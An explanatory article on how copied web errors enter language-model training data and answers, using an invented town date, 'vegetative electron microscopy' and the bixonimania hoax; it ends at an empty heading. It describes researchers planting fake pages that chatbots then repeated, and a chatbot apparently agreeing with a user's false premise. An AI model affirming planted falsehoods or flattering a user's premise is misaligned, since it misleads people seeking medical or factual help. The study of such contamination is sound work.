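# How factual errors spread through copied web pages into the training data of language models

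## From a web page to a model's answer

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, most of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them factual questions they once typed into a search engine. The web pages that models learn from contain mistakes, and people copy those mistakes from one page to another. For example, a newspaper reprints an article that contains a wrong date, a blogger translates it, and an encyclopedia editor cites the translation. One person's error then appears on many sites that seem to confirm one another. When developers train a model on those sites, whether it repeats the date depends partly on how many copies it learned from and whether it searches the web before it answers.

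### A wrong date and its copies

Harnwick is an invented town whose charter is dated 1742. A resident who runs a local-history site types 1724 by mistake. A hotel owner pastes the sentence into the hotel's website. A German travel blogger translates it, an encyclopedia editor cites the blog, and a teacher rewrites the encyclopedia article as a worksheet and posts it online. The town's archivist reads the charter and publishes the right year. A historian who has never seen the archivist's page reaches the same year from old tax rolls.

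A *copy* is a page that takes its claim from an earlier page, whether word for word or in new words, so the teacher's worksheet and the hotel's pasted sentence are both copies. The resident's page and its four copies form a *republication chain*, the series of pages through which a claim passes from its first source by reprint, translation, citation or rewriting. The archivist and the historian each wrote an *independent report*, a page whose author found the claim out without relying on the other pages that state it. 1724 leads by five pages to two, but at most one of the five authors consulted a record, and that one mistyped the year. Independent reports can still be wrong, since two historians can misread the same smudged charter, but their agreement is evidence in a way that the hotel's agreement with the resident is not.

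*Provenance* is where a claim came from and which pages it passed through. The date on the worksheet began as a typing error and passed through the German blog and then the encyclopedia. *Source reliability* is the share of a source's checkable claims that are true. If the resident's site makes 200 checkable claims and 190 are true, its reliability is 0.95, even though its founding date is wrong. The encyclopedia may well be more reliable overall, which makes this error more harmful, because readers who trust it will trust a date that its editor never checked. *Citation laundering* is this process, in which an unsupported claim gains authority because better-regarded sources cite it without checking it.

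### From the web to a training corpus

In a web crawl, a program called a crawler downloads a page, adds its links to a list of addresses to visit, and goes on to the next address. The most important crawl for language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that gives its archive away. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, the archive holds more than 10 petabytes and grows by about one crawl a month. The same page cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that developers had trained at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 on filtered versions of this data. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl.

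The most recent crawl ran from 6 to 19 November 2026 and captured 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 768 million of the addresses were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, so the archive often holds many captures of the same page. It never alters a stored capture, so if the Harnwick resident corrects the date, the older captures will still give 1724.

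Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally takes a subset of a site's pages and finds many of them through links from elsewhere. It also favours addresses on sites close to the well-linked core of the web. The encyclopedia article is therefore more likely to enter the archive than the resident's page or the archivist's, and a copy can be included without its original.

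In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. They examined 5.1 million archived pages and corrected for the error rates of the software that detects AI text. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the best connected. They did not measure whether the text was true or where its claims came from, but a language model can turn the Harnwick article into a new page at almost no cost, and that page is a copy like the teacher's.

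A *pretraining corpus* is the large collection of text on which developers first train a language model. Few developers document theirs in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models with their training data, does so in *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute began with 104 Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters removed spam, adult pages, pages of unsuitable length and everything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical documents, left 9.7 billion, from which the institute selected by topic and by an automatic quality score. The final mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined.

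If all seven Harnwick pages entered such a pipeline, the German blog would drop out at the language filter. The encyclopedia article would stay, without the page its editor relied on. The hotel's page would probably stay too, since only one sentence in it matches the resident's. The corpus would then hold four pages giving 1724 and two giving 1742, with no record of which page copied which.

None of these steps compares a claim with evidence, though some developers have added one that comes closer. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, with Common Crawl data up to October 2025. A language model scored every web document in it on factual accuracy and other qualities. Unless such a model can look things up, it relies only on what it learned in training, and its training data may also have included the copies of 1724.

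### How repeated statements become answers

Pretraining repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable. The goal is to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

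Suppose that the six remaining Harnwick pages all contain the words "Harnwick dates from", followed by a year, and that the model gives probability *q* to 1724 and 1 − *q* to 1742. Its average loss on the year is

−(4/6) log *q* − (2/6) log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest at *q* = 2/3. The best next-word predictor, in other words, reproduces the proportions of the corpus. Asked for the date, a model that always picks its most probable continuation will answer 1724 every time, and a model that draws at random from its probabilities will do so two times in three. The loss has no term for truth and none for independence. A copy counts as much as the archivist's report.

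In real training, no model fits its corpus perfectly, and six pages among billions have almost no effect. Models recall a fact better when more documents state it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), the accuracy of a model with 176 billion parameters (weights) rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from ten to ten thousand. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend across 38 models. Using invented facts, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) showed that each encounter slightly raises the probability the model gives a fact, and that part of this gain fades before the next encounter. Varied wording also helps, according to *Facts in Stats* (2025), which would give the rewritten worksheet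 an advantage over another paste of the same sentence.

After pretraining, developers teach the model to behave as an assistant, a stage called post-training. This corrects some errors from the corpus, mainly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it is unlikely to correct the wrong founding date of a small town.

### The weights and the live search

An error can reach an answer through the weights or through *retrieval*, the fetching of documents, for example by web search, for the model to read while it answers. The weights hold what the model learned in training and don't change until the developer trains it again. Retrieval depends on what is online that day. If the encyclopedia editor corrects the Harnwick article on Monday, a chatbot that searches may give the right year on Tuesday, while the same chatbot without search will keep giving 1724 for as long as the company offers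 that model. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval makes a model depend much less on its training text when the search finds a relevant document, but the systems they tested still did somewhat better on facts supported by many documents.

A screenshot of a chatbot's wrong answer seldom shows which route the error took, but the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data, sometimes can. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the wrong date first appeared online in March 2026 and Fable 5 repeats it, the error almost certainly came from a search or from the user's own question. If the error was online before the cutoff, it may have come from the training data, but a search could also have found it. A model can also be released months after its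 cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives 9 June 2026 as the release date, but because the cutoff was in January, the training data did not include a correction published in February.

A single cutoff date can also hide different cutoffs for different parts of the training data. In *Olmo 3*, the web pages run to December 2024, but the separate copy of Wikipedia runs only to March 2023. If an editor corrected the Harnwick date on Wikipedia in 2024, the correction would be too late for that copy, while web pages repeating the error could enter the corpus until the end of the year. The corrected article would be included only if the web crawler happened to capture it.

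Switching search off is the most direct test of where an error comes from. Without search, the model must answer from its weights and the wording of the question, so the question must not contain the error. Asking why Harnwick celebrates 1724, for example, supplies the date. If the model is right without search and wrong with it, retrieval caused the error. If it is wrong both ways, the weights alone can produce the error, though search may still have reinforced it.

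The citations that many chatbots show are useful but weaker evidence. If a chatbot links to the hotel's page and that page does give 1724, the date probably came from retrieval. But the model may already have had the date in its weights and then found a page that gave the same one. The link may also lead to a page with no date, and a missing link proves little if the product can search without showing what it found.

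### Inherited and invented errors

Even with search switched off, a model's wrong answers do not all come from wrong pages. An *inherited error* is a false answer that the model learned from false text. Models also make up false answers, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why they would do so even if every sentence in the training data were true.

Their argument turns a text generator into a judge of statements. Take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible errors chosen at random, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

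error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for a fact like a birthday, where 364 days are wrong and one is right. The term δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the corpus around the threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. So wherever a learner cannot tell true from false, a well-fitted model must produce falsehoods. Founding dates are an example, since nothing in Harnwick's name or situation reveals 1742. For such arbitrary facts, the share that appears only once in training sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that post-training does not remove these errors because most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten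 popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues' proofs assume a corpus without errors. The researchers discuss errors inherited from the corpus only briefly, under the old computing phrase "garbage in, garbage out", but these matter most for the spread of copied mistakes. Repetition reduces errors from guessing but reinforces inherited ones. A model has to guess a date that occurs only once, but has little reason to guess one that occurs on a thousand pages. If those pages all copy the same mistake, the model will give the wrong year as consistently as it gives the right year for a well-known event.

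Asking models the same question repeatedly can help distinguish copied mistakes from guesses, because guesses vary while a copied mistake tends to be a *coherent error*, one that takes the same form wherever it occurs. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles with three different years. One model, asked three times for his birthday, gave three different wrong days. If several models, each asked several times without search, all answer 1724, a common written source is the more likely explanation. The test can mislead, since models may share a preference for round numbers or familiar names, and a corpus may contain several rival errors about the same town.

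The word "hallucination" blurs the distinction because researchers define it in incompatible ways. In the 2025 paper it means a plausible falsehood, whatever its origin. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses an earlier definition by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, under which a fact is whatever the source of the training documents can contain. *Innovation* explains that a model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. By that standard, a model that repeats 1724 from the encyclopedia makes no error, and a model that answers 1742, the true year, hallucinates if no document of that kind gives it.

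The firmest evidence that a model inherited an error comes from its training text. Anyone with enough computing power can search the published training mix of an open model such as Olmo 3 for "Harnwick" and count how often each year appears. Commercial developers rarely allow this. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, cleaned by methods that include deduplication and classification. An outsider can show that the error was online before such a model's cutoff and that the model repeats it without search, but has to infer that the model learned it from the training data.

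## A scanning error that became a scientific term: "vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a laboratory technique that does not exist. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a sample to make a magnified image of its surface. In biology, a vegetative cell is a bacterium that is growing rather than dormant as a spore. The phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and several commercial language models have produced it. It probably originated in two unrelated accidents, one in English and one in Farsi.

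### Two columns and one dot

In 1959 the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed an article in two columns. One line of the left column ended with "vegetative", from the words "vegetative cell wall", and the line opposite it began with "electron microscopy". If the software that turns a scanned page into searchable text misses the gap between the columns, it reads straight across the page and produces "vegetative electron microscopy".

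Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about withdrawn papers, reported that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraud in research papers, had suggested this origin. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) identified two 1950s articles in that journal whose columns had run together in this way. The scanning error is well established. A Google search for the phrase returned the 1959 article, although a reader of the printed page would not find it there.

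The Farsi words for "scanning" (روبشی, *robeshi*) and "vegetative" (رویشی, *royeshi*) differ by one letter, which has one dot below it in the first word and two in the second. If an author types an extra dot, or a translator sees one, "scanning electron microscope" becomes "vegetative electron microscope". Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, and attribute it to this slip. They infer the cause from the spelling and cite no Farsi draft that contains the extra dot.

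### The papers that repeated it

A Retraction Watch reader found another case in an Iranian journal and dated it to 2020. The phrase appeared in the abstract on the journal's web page but not in the PDF, and crawlers are more likely to collect the web page.

The phrase attracted attention in November 2022, when a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus pointed it out on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The chemist had found it in *Photodegradation of ibuprofen laden-wastewater using sea-mud catalyst/H2O2 system* (2022), a study of removing a painkiller from hospital wastewater. Nicholas Wise of the University of Cambridge later matched that paper to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found several more papers with the phrase, most with authors from Iran.

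Advertisements of this kind are a sign of a *paper mill*, a business that fabricates research papers and submits them to journals for paying customers. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* estimates that about 2% of all journal submissions come from paper mills. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, journals have published more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years. The mills probably reuse template sentences and change only the specialist terms. If a template contains a wrong phrase, every paper made from it repeats the phrase, with no citations connecting the papers.

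Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, citing concerns about a group of articles that included compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases". The same wording appears in the retraction note for a review of graphene materials in the same journal, so "vegetative electron microscopy" was at most one of several reasons for the retraction. The Swiss publisher MDPI kept another paper but corrected "vegetative" to "scanning".

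Elsevier at first defended the phrase, which appears in a review by Saberi-Riseh, Gholizadeh Vazvani and colleagues (2023) in *Agricultural wastes*, published online in December 2023 and in print in February 2024. The company told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". A commenter on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a discussion on the language blog Language Hat, then read the paper and found that the sentence containing the phrase summarises a 2011 study of cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. That study had used scanning electron microscopy. The review had therefore replaced a correct term with a wrong one, and the editor's explanation gave the wrong term a meaning it had never had. Elsevier had issued a correction by April 2025.

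On 15 April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy", according to Snoswell and colleagues. The figure is approximate, since a search can also return the badly scanned 1959 article, which never used the phrase.

### The test on language models

To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the 1950s articles to continue. A model not trained on the joined columns should continue with something sensible. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older GPT-2, from 2019, and Google's BERT, from 2018, did not. The later GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error.

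The researchers published probabilities for one model, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues raw text. Its 17 most probable completions all contained the phrase, and these were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The phrase's probability can't be worked out from this ratio alone, because 66% against 30% would fit, and so would 2.2% against 1%.

To find the source, the researchers compared the models' training data. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-3's training data added a filtered version of Common Crawl's web archive, so the researchers named the archive as the most likely source. They could make the comparison only because OpenAI had listed the archive in its GPT-3 paper, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, which includes an interview with Witzenberger.

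The inference is reasonable but has gaps. Besides Common Crawl, GPT-3's training data added two collections of books that OpenAI never described. GPT-3 also has 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Larger models remember rare text better, so GPT-2 could have failed the test even if the scanned article was in its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training data of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so those models' results cannot narrow down the source.

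Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a *digital fossil*, an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce and that is nearly impossible to remove. The name suits a finished model, whose weights are fixed, better than it suits the technology as a whole. Each new model learns from a new selection of text, so whether the phrase survives depends on what that selection contains.

### Who put the phrase into the papers

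Magazinov's theory is that a model learned the phrase from the bad scan and that fraudulent authors then took it from the model's output. The Australian team's test supports only the first part, although Freethink reported that the team had "seemingly proven his theory right". The test showed that GPT-3 would continue a 1950s article with the phrase, but not whether it would write the phrase in the methods section of a new paper on wastewater. Nobody has shown that any of the 22 papers came from a model. *Incident 1044*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, more cautiously describes the tracing as reported and the contamination as purported.

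The phrase in the earliest known Iranian paper can't have come from a language model, because the paper appeared in 2017, before any of the tested models existed. Translation is the better explanation there. A commenter at Language Hat noticed that many of the papers print the correct abbreviation beside the wrong words, as in "vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". A translator could easily get the Farsi word wrong and leave the Latin letters SEM alone, whereas someone copying the phrase from the 1959 scan would have no reason to add them.

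Another commenter suggested that the phrase came from software that swaps words for synonyms to hide plagiarism. Such software has turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", but "vegetative" is not a synonym of "scanning" in English, so this explanation is weak.

The later papers are harder to explain because any of three processes could have produced the phrase. Other translators could have made the same mistake with the dot, a paper mill could have reused a sentence, or authors could have used a language model. The Telegram advertisement and the number of Iranian authors make a paper mill plausible. The main evidence for a language model is that the phrase became more common in the 2020s, after GPT-3's release. The ibuprofen paper went online on 3 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT, but developers could already buy access to GPT-3. There are so few papers that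 a single mill could account for most of the rise.

The scanning error may also have reinforced the mistranslation. One commenter at Language Hat imagined an overworked translator who doubts the phrase, searches for it, finds the 1959 article and takes it as independent confirmation that the term is real. There is no evidence that this happened, but the search results would have made it possible.

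### Searching the training text directly

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response from one of the Allen Institute's open OLMo models with all of that model's training data. The largest of the three supported models was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of "vegetative electron microscopy" are therefore next to one another in the index. A program can find them by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeating, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions.

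For each word of a response, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs word for word in the training data. It discards any match that lies inside a longer one, then keeps the passages least likely to match by chance, which it judges by multiplying the frequencies of each passage's tokens. A typical response of 458 tokens leaves 23 passages. The tool then fetches up to ten training documents for each passage, ranks them by the words they share with the question and the response, and shows them to the user. The process takes about 4.5 seconds. For most web documents, the user can also see the original address.

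A researcher could use the same index to test the link to Common Crawl, first giving an OLMo model the passages from the 1950s to see whether it completes them with the phrase. If it does, the researcher can search the index for every training document that contains the phrase. The underlying search engine is better for this than OLMoTrace, because it counts all occurrences while OLMoTrace displays only ten. The documents' addresses would show whether they are scans of the old articles, Iranian papers or news reports about the error. If a scan is among them and came from Common Crawl, the explanation for GPT-3 becomes more plausible. If the phrase is nowhere in the corpus and the model still produces it, a model can arrive at it without having seen it, which weakens the case for contamination.

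Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output. Showing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the matching documents and one without, which is affordable only for small models. OLMo's corpus also differs from GPT-3's, although both draw on Common Crawl. The tool finds only exact wording, so it would miss a Farsi caption with the extra dot, which may be where the English phrase came from.

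### Why a filter would delete the corrections

A keyword filter could remove every document that contains the phrase before training begins, but it would also remove documents that explain or correct the error, because it checks only whether the words occur. Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would remove their own article. MDPI's correction and the PubPeer comments have to quote the wrong term, so the filter would delete them along with the 22 papers. It would also delete the whole 1959 article because of a fault in its scan.

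A filter for training data would also catch only errors that someone has already noticed. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that searches 130 million articles a week for known suspicious phrases, has the same limitation. But the Screener only flags papers, which a person can then read, whereas a document that the filter removes by mistake is lost from the training data.

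Keeping the corrections in the training data has a drawback too. In pretraining, a page that calls "vegetative electron microscopy" nonsense still trains the model to predict "microscopy" after "vegetative electron". It also trains the model to predict words like "nonsense" nearby, so the same model could complete a 1950s passage with the phrase and, when asked, answer that the technique does not exist.

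Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on models released in 2026, whose training data may include much of this criticism. The training data of Claude Fable 5, for example, extends to eleven months after Retraction Watch published its article. A new test would need to include the old passages, a direct question about the technique and a request to write up an experiment that used SEM. Only the write-up would show whether a model still puts the error into new papers.

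## Bixonimania, an invented disease cited as real

Unlike "vegetative electron microscopy", a term that nobody set out to create, bixonimania is a disease that a medical researcher in Sweden invented in 2024 to find out whether chatbots would repeat it. Several did, and so did a journal article about real patients. That article is a short, well-documented example of citation laundering, a process that a neurologist had mapped in detail fifteen years earlier.

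### How citation creates authority

In citation laundering, a better-regarded author repeats an unchecked claim and readers trust it because of where it now appears, as with the Harnwick date. No one has to lie for this to happen. A reference looks the same whether the citing author studied the source or only skimmed its abstract, and few readers open the source to find out. Once a third author cites the better-regarded work instead, readers no longer see the original source. The citations can become circular when Wikipedia is one of the sources.

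Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, measured this process for the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid and that it injures the fibres. β amyloid is the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg searched PubMed, the main index of medical literature, for every English-language paper that addressed the claim up to October 2007, and recorded which papers each one cited for it. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations.

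Very few of those papers reported evidence. Greenberg compared ten that reported experiments on patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Later authors cited the ten papers 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the four supportive ones.

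The belief grew mainly through papers that had no data on the claim, especially reviews. Greenberg counted *citation paths*, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another in any number of steps. If a review cites the four supportive papers and 20 later papers cite the review, these 24 citations create 104 paths, because each later paper also reaches all four data papers through the review. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. Critical citations reached only 21, and critical paths 28. One review was on 63% of all the paths in the network, and 95% passed through four reviews by a single research group.

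To find out which papers had become authorities, Greenberg used a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed for web pages. Each paper receives two scores, which depend on each other:

authority of a paper = sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it

hub score of a paper = sum of the authority scores of the papers it cites

A computer repeats the two sums, rescaling the results each time, until the scores settle. The scores depend only on who cites whom, so a paper can rank highly without containing any data. The ten highest-ranked papers were the four supportive data papers, five papers on animal or cell models and one review. Greenberg then simulated a network in which authors who made the claim had also cited the equivalent critical work. In this network, five of the six neglected papers also became authorities.

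Citations also presented a hypothesis as fact. One of the data papers had suggested that certain deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later review cited that paper when stating as fact that the deposits appear before the fibres develop holes, which the paper had not shown. The idea appeared as hypothesis, likelihood or fact in 27 papers with 37 supporting citations, but nine of those citations were to papers that did not address the order of events. Greenberg called the change from hypothesis to fact *citation transmutation* and these nine references *dead end citations*. He also found *citation diversion*, in which an author cites a paper but changes its meaning. One study had found no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three reviews cited it as confirmation, and within ten years those three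 citations had led to 7,848 citation paths.

The same distortions appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg obtained copies of nine successful proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, and eight of them contained biased or invented support for the claim.

Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the claim was true, and researchers went on arguing about the disease. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that inflammation comes before degeneration. Sorting citations into supportive and critical also takes judgement, and a second investigator checked only 17% of the papers, though these included all those with primary data. Because Greenberg mapped a single claim, chosen for its importance to patients, the study shows how unfounded authority can arise but not how often it does.

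### A disease with warnings built in

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where chatbots get their information. She said in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a *Scientific American* podcast, that because the models rely on Common Crawl, she planned to put an invented word on a few open websites. She also planned to add a fake researcher at a fake university, since universities rank highly as sources.

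Bixonimania is an invented disease that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. The word first appeared on 16 March 2024, in a post on the blogging site Medium that asked how many people suffer from it. The team that invented the disease published two blog posts and then two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The server Preprints.org received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) on 15 April and put it online on 26 April. *Bixonimania* (2024), which describes a supposed randomised trial, followed on 6 May.

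Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues made the fraud easy to detect. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not for skin conditions. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, and the author's university does not exist. The full title of the May preprint ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design". Its methods section says that "fifty made-up individuals" were recruited, and its funding statement thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery".

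Readers need a little knowledge to recognise some of the warnings. The May preprint reports stronger effects in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin by its response to sunlight, has only six types, numbered I to VI. The "blue light" in both preprints has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The May preprint also cites two articles from 2023 with "bixonimania" in their titles, at least a few months before the word existed. Both articles are invented, so anyone who looked them up would have found nothing.

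Several accounts of the experiment mention a planted sentence stating that the entire paper is made up, but the May preprint, which the journal article cited, does not contain it. The preprint's plainest warnings are in the methods and funding sections. To recognize the hoax, someone who read only the title and abstract would have had to notice the skin types, the wavelengths or the joke in the title.

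### The paper that cited it

The journal article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), appeared on 27 November 2024 in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal owned by Springer Nature. The researchers examined 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM), at a teaching hospital in the Indian state of Haryana. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In the discussion, just after a passage on screens and eye strain, the researchers wrote that bixonimania "is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that "further research on the mechanism is underway", citing the May preprint.

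The wording changed along the way, much as it had in Greenberg's network. The preprint's abstract introduces the link to blue light as a hypothesis, though it later claims that the fake trial supports it. The *Cureus* article simply describes the disease as "linked" to blue light. The preprint calls further research "warranted", while the article reports it as "underway", although no such research existed. The description of the condition also changed from one that turns eyelids pink to a form of brown or dark pigmentation.

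The sentence added nothing to the article's data, but it made the finding on screen time look less isolated. Banchhor and colleagues say that only about 100 indexed articles cover dark circles, compared with 150 million search results on treatments for them. With so few articles, a search for blue light and eyelid pigmentation could easily turn up a new preprint on that subject.

How the preprint reached the reference list is unknown. The entry gives the correct title, authors and web address, so it was not made up, as chatbots' references sometimes are. A person may have found the preprint with a search engine, or a chatbot with search may have supplied it. If a chatbot did, an AI system helped make the claim look credible before other AI systems read the paper that cited it. There is no evidence for this beyond Osmanovic Thunström's general suspicion that researchers now rely on AI tools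 without reading the sources.

The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication, after *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which gives the reason as "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". One of the other two may be the reference for an eye sign of thyroid disease, which leads to a review of the concept of stress. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania*, which the article had cited, on 10 April. Neither step changes the copies that Common Crawl may have captured before then.

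### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker described the experiment in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (*Nature*, 7 April 2026). On 13 April 2024, four weeks after the first blog post, Microsoft's Copilot answered that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". The same day, Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light. On 27 April, the AI search engine Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people. That month, ChatGPT was also telling users whether their symptoms fitted the disease.

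Press reports generally attribute the chatbots' answers about bixonimania to the preprints, but Copilot and Gemini gave theirs thirteen days before either preprint was online. If those answers came from the web at all, they came from the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that she had not expected the blog posts to be enough.

The dates also rule out pretraining as the route for these early answers, because no company collected a corpus, trained a model on it and released the model in the four weeks after the word first appeared. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls the false answers a direct consequence of the chatbots' "training data and response generation processes". Osmanovic Thunström's emphasis on Common Crawl encourages that reading, although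 she also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet.

That leaves retrieval and the wording of the question, and some answers separate the two better than others. Copilot's sentence contains no detail from the blog posts, and the word "indeed" suggests that it was agreeing with the user. A model with no information about bixonimania could have produced it. Gemini's mention of blue light is more specific and suggests retrieval, unless the question had already mentioned it. Perplexity's figure is the best evidence of retrieval, because the abstract that went online the day before gives the same prevalence, "roughly 1 in 90,000". The Medium post that asked how many people have the disease may also have contained the figure, but either way Perplexity almost certainly took it from a page that the team had planted.

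Osmanovic Thunström also tried questions that did not contain the name. She described pink eyelids, and the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She then said she was not in pain, spent a lot of time at a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot moved on to other conditions, including hyperpigmentation, and finally reached bixonimania. Because the word was invented, the system must have taken it from the planted pages or from text based on them. It took a lot of steering to get that answer, and a person with sore eyes who asked once would probably have heard about conjunctivitis.

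She believes that the *Cureus* article made the models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible for chatbots that search, since a journal article looks like a better source than a blog, but she reports no comparison of answers before and after November 2024. That comparison would be hard to interpret, because the companies replaced their models and changed their search tools over the same period. A better test would ask one model the same question twice, with and without the article in its search results.

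### One disease and no control

The experiment had no control group. The simplest control would have been another invented disease with an equally medical-sounding name that the team never published anything about. If chatbots had described that one just as confidently, answers like Copilot's would be evidence that they go along with a user's premise, rather than that they copy false pages. The team also published only example answers, without reporting how many times it asked or how often a chatbot said that it knew of no such disease.

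Bixonimania was also an easy error to spread. A search for an ordinary medical mistake also finds pages that get the matter right, but for two years almost every page that mentioned bixonimania treated it as real. If a chatbot relied on its search results, only the warnings in the preprints contradicted them. The experiment shows that a few planted pages can mislead chatbots about a subject on which no other information exists, but it gives little idea of how many pages would be needed to displace a well-documented fact.

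In March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it described the disease as real, as Tangermann recounts. Because the answers came so close together, they may well have come from the same weights and differed because of other search results or the random choice of words. OpenAI replied that its models had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. After *Nature* published its report, several chatbots began to describe the disease as a hoax. Chatbots that search would be expected to change their answers this quickly, because the first pages they find now explain the experiment.

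### Whether the claim also entered training

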